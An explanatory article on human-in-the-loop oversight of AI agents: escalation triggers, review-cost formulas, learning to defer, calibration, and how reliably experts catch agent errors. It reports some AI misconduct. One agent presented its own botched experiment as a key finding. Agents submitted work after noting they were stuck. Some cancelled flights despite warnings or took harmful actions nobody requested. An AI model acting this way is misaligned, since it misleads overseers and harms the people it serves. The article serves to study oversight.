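# Human-in-the-loop design for AI agents, and whether expert corrections improve them over time

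## What a human-in-the-loop system is and why experts are kept in it

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated system in which a person takes part in some of the decisions. The phrase is older than today's AI. Engineers used it for simulators with a live pilot or driver, and writers on weapons use it for systems that fire only when a person starts the action. With AI agents, it covers any arrangement in which a person can approve, change or take over the agent's work. The person can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone, and the agent can learn not to repeat it, but only if the system is built to learn from corrections.

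### Terms

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as calling tools, editing files, answering customers or moving a robot. Suppose an online shop uses one for customer support. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, writes a reply and sometimes issues a refund. An experienced clerk works alongside it as the expert, meaning someone the shop trusts to judge these cases better than the agent does, whether or not that trust is correct.

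A correction is anything the clerk does that shows how the agent's output should have differed. The clerk can edit a reply, reject a refund with a reason, state a rule for future cases, or temporarily run the conversation, which is called a takeover. Escalation means passing a case from the agent to the clerk. The agent, the clerk or monitoring software can start it.

A human is in the loop when a person, such as a clerk, must or can act on an agent's reply before it becomes final. The human is on the loop when the agent sends replies by itself while the clerk watches and may step in. Companies often use both. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* (2026), Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT-services company Cognizant, describes agents whose transactions need a person's signature for legal, regulatory or ethical reasons. As trust in the agents grows, Cognizant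 moves more work to on-the-loop processes, where a second agent may watch the first and decide that a transaction needs a human.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential act. In machine learning, the human provides responses that become training data. A pilot or weapons officer deals with the event at hand, whereas the responses in machine learning are meant to change how the system behaves afterwards.

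### Two jobs

The shop's written policy allows returns within 30 days, but every experienced clerk knows of an unwritten exception: the shop takes back Christmas presents until the end of January. When a customer asks on 20 January to return headphones bought in early December, the agent drafts a refusal and the clerk changes it to a refund. The first purpose of keeping the clerk in the loop is to correct individual cases like this one.

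Its second job is to make the agent err less on later cases, which the first job does not do. Using a language model does not alter its parameters. Unless someone puts the clerk's edit into text that the agent will read, or trains the model on it, the edit stays in the ticket history and the agent refuses the next customer on the same grounds. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake twenty times a week and the clerk catches it every time. After a year the clerk has made 1,040 nearly identical corrections, and the agent is no better. Because every reply sent is right, neither the customers nor a manager who looks only at those replies can tell this system from one that learns.

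Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), who present Google Cloud's *Agent Gym* framework, write that an agent's behaviour is frozen when a company deploys it, while the business rules and odd cases it must handle keep changing. They say existing approaches offer no structured way to correct the agent after that without modifying its source code. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) identifies a similar problem in best-of-N methods, which generate several candidate answers, keep one and discard the rest, even though the rejected answers could have served as a memory of what not to do.

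The clerk can also do the second job without the first. If the clerk reads a sample of closed cases every Friday and writes new rules from them, later customers benefit, but the customers in the sample have already received their wrong answers.

### One pass around the loop

A loop that does both jobs has six steps.

1. Select. Something decides which cases the clerk sees. The shop might send every refund above a certain sum, every case the agent marks as uncertain, and a few at random. The headphones arrive by one of these routes or the clerk never sees them.
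2. Judge. The clerk decides whether the draft is right and, if not, what should replace it. The share of the agent's errors that the clerk finds and fixes is the catch rate (*c*). The share of correct drafts that the clerk makes wrong is the false correction rate (*f*).
3. Record. The system stores what the clerk changed and, ideally, why. "Refund granted" alone does not show whether the reason was the season, the product or a soft-hearted clerk.
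4. Update. Someone, or some program, turns the record into a change in the agent. Context adaptation changes the text the agent is given, for instance by adding a rule about January returns. Weight adaptation trains the numerical parameters of its model.
5. Check. The shop runs the changed agent on a held-out test, made of cases that played no part in the corrections or the training. It looks for improvement on late returns and also for regressions, cases the agent used to handle correctly and now gets wrong. A carelessly worded January rule might have it refunding everything.
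6. Redeploy. The new version replaces the old, and the clerk begins to see its output.

A break at any step after the second leaves the first job intact and stops the other.

*AskALCF* (2026), an agent that supports users of high-performance computers, shows the later steps in practice. Its experts supply corrected routes for requests, with written reasons. The developers use these to change the harness, which is the software and instructions around the model, but do not change the model's weights. They test each change against a fixed set of expert answers drawn from separate sessions, and promote it only if the cases it was meant to fix improve and results on a set of control cases hold steady. A human reviewer must approve anything that reaches users. These checks are needed because language models give varying answers to the same input, and a small change of prompt can produce an apparent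 gain that vanishes on a second run.

In other designs, the agent starts the exchange. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes an agent for operations staff who use runbooks, which are written procedures for handling incidents. When the agent detects a gap in its documentation, it asks the operator for the missing knowledge, and the operator decides what the agent should learn.

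### Why keep experts

The most obvious reason to keep experts in the loop is that agents still get professional work wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on its own staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

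In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that Epoch scores such work by the share of items on a grading sheet that the output satisfies. Epoch could hand a task over only if the score were 100%. With any lower score, a person still has to find and fix each fault. In the October round they use as an example, the leaders were the slightly older Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 65%. That round set six models 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Some of the faults were hard to see. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who had never run such an experiment could easily have believed it.

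Eleven tasks at one research organisation cannot establish how well an agent handles parcels and refunds, and the models did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended work. The range of tasks models can do also changes. Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Still, the result is recent, it covers the strongest public models, and the graders knew what good work in that office looks like.

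The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026) reports a trial of using AI models instead of people to check agents' work. The trial used the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects that human evaluators grade against a professional's version. The AI judges ranked the agents in the right order but scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. Judging the work required opening and inspecting the files in professional software, which agents were bad at. Those models date from July or earlier, so newer ones may judge better.

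Experts also know things that nobody has written down. The practice with the January returns could be written in one sentence, but much professional judgment is harder to put into words. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) treats interaction between expert and agent as a way to capture that judgment. The study adapted agents individually to 30 experts over 600 tasks in writing and visual creation. It builds on earlier research in which agents that improved only by reflecting on their own past attempts stopped improving without new information from outside. *The Digital Apprentice* adds that the usual methods of training on human preferences fit a model to a population, so they miss how the particular professional directing it works.

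Conditions also change. The shop may switch couriers or drop the January practice, and an agent tuned to last year's cases will then make mistakes that no test before deployment could have caught. A clerk who hears about the change can correct the first affected case.

Experts are also kept in the loop so that a person is responsible for the agent's decisions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, the human operator remains accountable for whatever the system does. Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, told TechTarget that a company should name the person responsible for a decision and let that person halt it without penalty. Leiva would leave rule-bound work such as package routing to the agent, send exceptions to a person for review, and reserve legal and ethical decisions for a human. Even if agents improved enough that they rarely made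 mistakes, a customer with a complaint would still need someone who can answer for the decision.

The law sometimes requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard what the system does. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

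As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products, and explains that lawmakers wanted technical standards to be ready first. A shop's returns agent would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk class. For high-risk systems, the oversight powers that Mitchell and colleagues list all belong to the loop's first job, so a company could give its staff all of them without ever feeding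 an override back into the agent.

### The case against

Expert time is expensive, and agents produce more work than experts can read. If the shop's agent handles 2,000 cases a day and a careful check takes three minutes, checking them all takes 100 hours, a full day's work for twelve or thirteen clerks. The shop might then do as well to have the clerks answer the customers themselves. Review also adds delay, because even a correct reply that the agent drafts at nine in the evening waits until a clerk comes in. Moving the clerk onto the loop removes the wait, but a refund may go out before anyone looks at it. *The Digital Apprentice* says the two designs "either scale poorly or intervene too late" for the work agents do.

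Longer tasks give the reviewer more to check. Mitchell and colleagues point out that to supervise an agent properly, a person has to follow its plan, its written reasoning, the tools it picks and the arguments it passes to them, all of which the agent generates faster than anyone can meaningfully review. People respond by approving without looking, which researchers call approval fatigue.

The loop may then exist in name only. Leiva compares the phrase "human in the loop" to a form that people sign and no one reads, and blames companies that give the reviewer no real authority. Fern Halper, an industry analyst whom TechTarget also interviewed, asks whether the person is reasoning about the work or merely clicking "approved". Such a loop may be worse than none, since people can point to the reviewer's signature even though the review gives little protection. Mitchell and colleagues find the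 same weakness in governance frameworks, which list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

This worry goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on chemical plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the duty of watching the machine. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

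Operators can also lose their skills. Someone who has only monitored a plant for months may no longer be able to control it manually with the same skill, yet must take over when it is behaving strangely. Unused knowledge also becomes hard to recall, and Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Halper makes the same point about call centres, where AI agents now do much of the work on which junior staff used to learn, so the people who receive the difficult exceptions have had less practice at resolving them. Bainbridge also called the human's task impossible when a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, since the person then has no clear grounds for overruling it.

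Only part of this applies to a support desk. Bainbridge's operators sometimes had seconds or minutes to stabilise a running process, and manual operators came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its state. A support case can usually wait while the clerk reads the history. The impossible task also matters less where agents remain below professional standard, as they did in Epoch's tests. The loss of skill and the dullness of watching still apply. Mitchell and colleagues, who extend the argument to AI agents, rely partly on self-reports and early studies. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is still unfolding. That answer is persuasive for an agent working through dozens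 of steps, but weaker for a single drafted reply, which a clerk can judge much like a search result.

Bainbridge recommended that operators keep in practice by taking hands-on control for part of every shift, or by using a simulator if that wasn't possible. Operators need this practice more as the automation improves, and Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might require the greatest investment in training. The shop's clerk would also need more practice if the correction loop worked. A clerk who once saw a wrong reply every hour would see one a week, among thousands of good ones, and would have answered few customers unaided in the meantime.

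## Choosing which cases go to the expert

The shop's clerks cannot check all of a day's 2,000 cases, so the shop needs a way to choose which ones they read. This choice limits both how much the clerks can fix and what they can teach the agent, because they can do neither with a case they never see.

### What sends a case to the expert

Four kinds of trigger are in use, and the simplest is a fixed rule. The shop might send a clerk every refund above $150. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a much broader default rule. It asked the user for approval before running commands or modifying files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. A fixed rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how likely an error is. The clerk has to review a $160 refund even if it is plainly right, while a plainly wrong refund of $140 never reaches them.

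The agent can also escalate a case itself when its estimated confidence is low or when it gets stuck and asks a question. This works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

A separate monitor can choose cases for the expert without relying on the agent's self-assessment. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a software guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows actions that score below a threshold, and sends the rest to a person.

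Finally, a person watching the agent can decide to interrupt. They may notice something no rule or score covers, but only if they are paying attention.

Companies often combine these triggers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such system, which became the default on most individual and team plans. The system first applies the user's permission rules, except very broad ones. A classifier then blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

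### When a check pays for itself

Let *q* be the probability that the agent's output is wrong, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *r* the cost of one review. If nobody checks the case, the expected cost is *qL*. If the clerk checks it, the shop pays *r*, and the customer can still get a wrong answer. Either the agent was wrong and the clerk missed it, which has probability *q*(1 − *c*), or the agent was right and the clerk spoiled the reply, which has probability (1 − *q*)*f*. The expected cost with review is therefore

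r + L[q(1 − c) + (1 − q)f].

Review pays when this is less than *qL*, which simplifies to

L[qc − (1 − q)f] > r.

Solving for *q* gives the threshold:

q > (r/L + f) / (c + f).

Suppose an error costs the shop $200 and a review costs $6. The clerk catches 80% of errors and spoils 2% of correct drafts. A review is then worth its cost when *q*, the chance that the draft is wrong, is above (0.03 + 0.02) / (0.8 + 0.02), or about 6.1%. If *q* is 20%, a review prevents $28.80 of expected loss for $6. If *q* is only 1%, the clerk is more likely to spoil a good reply than to fix a bad one, and a review adds $2.36 of expected loss, excluding the $6 review cost. Even free reviews would increase expected loss when *q* is below 2.4%.

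The threshold falls sharply as the cost of an error rises. If an error costs $20, review pays only when *q* is above 39%; if an error costs $2,000, review pays when *q* is above 2.8%. A limit on refund size is thus a crude version of the rule, because it responds to *L* but ignores *q*.

Published versions of the rule differ mainly in how they treat the reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes the reviewer is always right, so *c* is 1, *f* is 0, and review pays whenever *q* exceeds *r*/*L*, which is 3% for the shop. If the shop used that threshold with its real clerk, it would lose money on every case it sent with *q* between 3% and 6.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses a single probability that an error remains after review. If that probability and the price of a review are high enough, no case is worth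 reviewing, however doubtful it looks.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental monitoring, also separates false alarms from misses. The two can cost very different amounts, so the right threshold depends on what the model predicted. In that study, review broke even when reviewers were about 93% accurate, so reviews by someone who was right 90% of the time cost more than they saved.

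Clerks may not have time for every case that passes the threshold. If the shop has room for only 300 reviews a day, it does best to choose the 300 cases with the largest expected savings, and each extra slot then saves no more than the one before it. *Queue & AI* (2026) also counts the delay that reviewing one draft causes for everything behind it, so the threshold should rise when the reviewer is busy. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the reviewer's reliability falls as escalations pile up, so a guard that escalates too much makes its own reviewer less reliable. If a long day cut the clerk's catch rate from 80% to 50%, the shop's threshold would rise from 6.1% to 9.6%.

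### Cases worth learning from

So far the rule counts only the first job of the loop. A correction may also prevent later errors. If *v* is the expected value of what the correction teaches, review pays when

L[qc − (1 − q)f] + v > r.

Suppose a customer disputes a $2,000 bulk order, and the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong. A check prevents $124 of expected loss, so the clerk should do it, but *v* is close to zero because the circumstances will probably never recur.

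The other case is a January return of a $20 present, with a 30% chance that the agent is wrong. A check costs $6 and prevents only $4.52 of loss on this return. However, if the agent is wrong, it will make the same mistake on 40 more returns before the end of the month, at a total cost of $800. There is a 24% chance that the clerk finds a real error, and a 1.4% chance that the clerk wrongly changes a good reply and teaches the agent something false. That makes *v* about $181, so checking the $20 return is a better use of the clerk's time than checking the $2,000 order.

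If the correction never changes the agent, *v* is zero. *v* also drops quickly when the expert corrects the same mistake repeatedly. The tenth correction saves as much on its own case as the first did, but the agent learns almost nothing new from it.

A shop can look up what a refund costs, but it has to guess *v*. The best-known stand-in for *v* is the model's uncertainty. This idea comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the program picks the examples that a person labels. Lewis and Gale (1994) named the method uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to sort news stories by topic when most topics were rare. If one story in 1,000 is about the topic, a random 500 will usually include none, so labeling them all teaches the program very little.

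Their program starts with a few labelled examples and trains a classifier. It applies the classifier to all the unlabelled texts, gets labels for those it is least sure about, retrains, and repeats. For a yes-or-no topic *C*, it looks for the text *x* with the smallest value of

|P(C | x) − 0.5|,

where P(C | x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that *x* belongs to the topic. With more than two classes, a common version picks the text whose most probable class has the lowest probability.

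Lewis and Gale tested having a classifier choose the headlines it was least sure about, using 319,463 Associated Press headlines and ten rare topics. Each run began with three examples of the topic and added four headlines in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999 labels. Random sampling needed up to 500 times as many labels to reach the same quality. The labels came from the agency's own keywords, so no expert had to judge a thousand borderline headlines in a row.

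Uncertainty sampling doesn't account for the cost of an error, so it ranks a $5 voucher decision with a 50% chance of error above a $2,000 order decision with a 10% chance. It also leaves out how many similar cases will follow.

### Robots that predict when a person would step in

Uncertainty can mislead even as a guide to what is worth learning. People often train robots by watching them and taking over when something goes wrong, but constant watching is tiring. With "robot-gated" methods, the robot calls for the person instead. Some earlier methods of this kind, such as Ensemble-DAgger, train several versions of the controller and call for help when their proposed actions disagree.

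*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compared an uncertainty measure with an expert's interventions in a driving simulator. When the car in front turned suddenly, the expert wanted to take over, but the measure gave no warning. It did trigger a request for help on a curve that the agent could already handle.

Their alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, learns to predict when the expert would intervene. The expert watches the first one or two runs and takes over as needed. From these records the system trains a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which scores an action *a* in a situation *s*. The score should be near −1 if the expert would leave the action alone and near +1 if the expert would step in. If *e* is what the expert did in situation *s* and *a* is what the agent would do, training minimises

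E[(Q(s, e) + 1)²] + E[D · (Q(s, a) − 1)²].

E is the average over the recorded situations. *D* is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a set tolerance, and 0 if they don't. As the agent learns to act like the expert, *D* becomes 0 in more situations and the agent asks for help less often. Another training term spreads high scores back to the situations that lead up to trouble, so the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake.

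The agent calls the expert when *Q* exceeds the 95th percentile of its scores from when the agent was driving by itself. The agent takes back control once its proposed action is close enough to the expert's.

With 2,000 steps of expert involvement, agents trained this way completed 82% of test drives, compared with 60% for Ensemble-DAgger and 58% for Thrifty-DAgger, another uncertainty-based method. The expert completed 84%. In a maze-like grid, the new method succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 42% for Thrifty-DAgger, and used about 400 expert steps instead of 2,000. Without the look-ahead term, success on the driving test fell to 57%. However, the "expert" in these tests was a trained neural network. The method assumes that the expert acts correctly, so it might learn much less from people who hesitate or disagree with one another.

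*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tests a monitor that decides when a human operator should take over, using real two-armed robots on nine tasks. The monitor stores camera views and movements from successful runs. Before the robot moves, the monitor looks for stored moments that resemble both the current camera views and the robot's planned movement. After several poor matches in a row it gives the operator control, and after several good ones it returns control to the robot. The thresholds come from successful demonstrations held out of training, so nobody has to tune them by hand. Compared with letting operators choose when to step in, the monitor took less of their time, and the robots succeeded more often after training on the recorded takeovers.

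### Learning to defer

A good choice of cases also depends on what the expert is good at. Learning to defer jointly trains the part of a system that routes cases and the part that answers them, using data on how well the expert does. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced it as an extension of rejection learning, in which a model may decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty each time. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the loss from the expert's answer to the case.

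Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every example, as it would be for an expert who never made mistakes.

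Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard form. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer and *m* the expert's. Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the system sends the case to the expert and 0 if it doesn't. Training aims to minimise the average of

(1 − d(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] + d(x) · 1[m ≠ y],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The system pays for the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's on the cases it sends. The best router sends *x* to the expert when

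P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x),

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Neural networks cannot train directly on a loss that jumps between 0 and 1. A method that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020 gets around this by giving the classifier one extra output, for "defer", and a smooth loss that rewards this output only on examples the expert got right.

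Most systems that route cases to an expert treat the expert's ability as fixed. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They therefore built a router that accounts for the time and the expert's recent record.

The researchers tested the system on image sorting, with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. For the steadiest annotator, it rose by 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest was indistinguishable from chance. Results on chest X-rays also improved, but the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue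 in that test to bring out differences between methods.

Most of the benefit came from the pattern the router had learned in training. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. If that holds elsewhere, the shop could get much of the benefit by sending fewer borderline cases to clerks late in a shift.

The method is harder to apply to an agent that writes replies or edits software. Training the router requires many cases that have both a known correct answer and an expert's answer, and open-ended work seldom has a single correct answer. The system can also measure an expert's performance only on the cases it sends them. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a system that pays a fee for each expert answer and generally cannot observe how the experts it did not consult would have done. Mou and colleagues suggest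 occasionally deferring a case just to check whether a tired expert has recovered.

### When the agent is confident and wrong

The review rule is only as good as the estimate of *q*. An agent is well calibrated if the error rates it predicts match how often it is wrong. For example, it should be wrong on about 10% of the cases to which it gives a 10% chance of error.

Suppose the shop's agent reports a 2% chance of error on some class of returns when the true figure is 20%. These cases all fall below the 6.1% threshold, so none reaches a clerk. Out of 1,000 such cases, the agent gets 200 wrong, which costs the shop $40,000. Checking them all would have cost $6,000 and prevented $28,800 of that loss. The shop also doesn't learn about the problem, because the clerk's log contains only cases above the threshold. Reviewing a small random sample of the unchecked cases would reveal it. Fifty of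 these cases would contain about ten errors, and the clerk would find eight of them, for $300 of reviewing.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that, when the escalation threshold is set correctly, expected loss rises with the size of the bias in an agent's estimate of its own accuracy, whether that estimate is too high or too low. An overconfident agent acts when it should escalate, and an underconfident one wastes the reviewer's time. They then tested eight models on decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. They gave each model an accuracy figure for the case and recorded how often it escalated at each accuracy level. Then they removed the figure and used the escalation rate to infer the model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy.

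By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average implied accuracy was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. Its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. A company that checks only average calibration would miss these errors.

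The eight models also differed in how likely they were to escalate at a given accuracy, and their size did not predict this. GPT-5-mini was as likely to escalate as to act when its accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano was equally likely to do either at 91%.

Instructions helped some models. When an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time. Telling it this ratio raised its score to 64%, and also letting it reason at length raised it to 79%. After training on worked calculations it scored 100%, even on the film decisions, which it had not trained on. The prompts for these tests included the accuracy figure, *q*. Without *q*, the model made figures up, and its score dropped to about 84%.

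### Whether agents ask for help

An agent in the middle of a long task rarely has an accuracy figure, so it has to notice when something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tested this on 300 software and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. Agents could ask a simulated colleague, a language model that answered only questions about one of the gaps.

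Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. Both of the lower scores were still the best of the four models. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks.

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions and never noticed the gap. Claude was better at noticing, but in 45% of one group of its failures it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem, because Opus 4.6 found 11% of the database gaps when it had only the written task, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

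Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents almost never pass without asking, so ordinary work would show a smaller drop. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for relevant questions and penalising it for irrelevant ones. The model became better at both asking questions and solving new tasks. Training on database work also helped with software work, and vice versa.

Every task in *HiL-Bench* calls for a question, but *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents hold back when they should act. It has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent must get both right to score, so an agent that always acts scores zero. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the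 tasks they should carry out and 59% of those they should not.

In 74% of failures on tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent went ahead after a tool had returned the warning sign. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The models were also no more reliable at stopping when an action would change something than when the task was only to write a report. For actions that nobody can undo, a company therefore needs a fixed rule or a monitor as well as the agent's own requests for help.

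Neither test includes the models that led Epoch's results in November. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found no steady trend. Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping from one generation to the next, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at stopping.

### How people approve and interrupt coding agents

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after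 50 or more prompts. If the shop's clerk caught only 13.6% of errors and the shop's other figures stayed the same, review would be worthwhile only for cases with at least a 32% chance of being wrong.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate alongside the 89%, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the classifier would block safe work. Auto mode also did better among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

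Users review plans more closely than permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does, while a permission prompt concerns one technical command among dozens or hundreds that day. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet carried it out. The shop might likewise learn more by showing a clerk the agent's plan for a complicated complaint than by asking the clerk to approve each database lookup.

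A fixed rule for when to ask for approval can also fail if it produces too many prompts, because users may bypass it. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything.

In an earlier Anthropic report, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share grows with experience. These figures suggest that people shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

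On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Counting pauses and interruptions does not show whether the agent asked about the right things or how many mistakes users let pass. *HiL-Bench* measured whether agents asked about the right things, and the models did badly.

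## How reliably experts find and fix an agent's errors

Sending the right cases to an expert helps only if the expert judges them well. The shop example uses invented figures, in which the clerk catches 80% of the agent's errors and spoils 2% of its correct drafts. Studies of real reviewers often find a lower catch rate (*c*) and a higher false correction rate (*f*). An error that the clerk misses also gives the agent no correction to learn from, and if the clerk spoils a good draft, the agent may learn the mistake and repeat it to later customers.

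### Whether people and AI do better together

If the agent is wrong with probability *q*, the share of outputs that are right after review is

(1 − q)(1 − f) + qc.

Review raises an agent's accuracy only when the reviewer fixes more outputs than they spoil. If the agent gets a share *q* of its outputs wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share *c* of those but spoils a share *f* of the good ones, then *qc* must be greater than (1 − *q*)*f*. An agent that is right 90% of the time produces nine good outputs for every bad one, so a reviewer who fixes half of its errors but spoils 6% of its good outputs lowers its accuracy to 89.6%.

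Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the experiments that allow this comparison. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These reported 106 experiments, each of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results into 370 effect sizes, using a measure called Hedges' *g*:

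g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s.

*M*₁ is the average score of people working with AI, *M*₂ is the average score of whatever they are compared with, and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. *J*, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A shop that compares clerks who have the agent with clerks who don't could therefore report a success, even if the agent would do better without the clerks.

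The result depended on the kind of task. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but did better when creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The second figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a creative task has routine parts that the AI can fill in around a person's idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between them. Approving a refund is this kind of decision, while rewriting a clumsy reply is closer to a creative task.

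Who was better at the task mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. At identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

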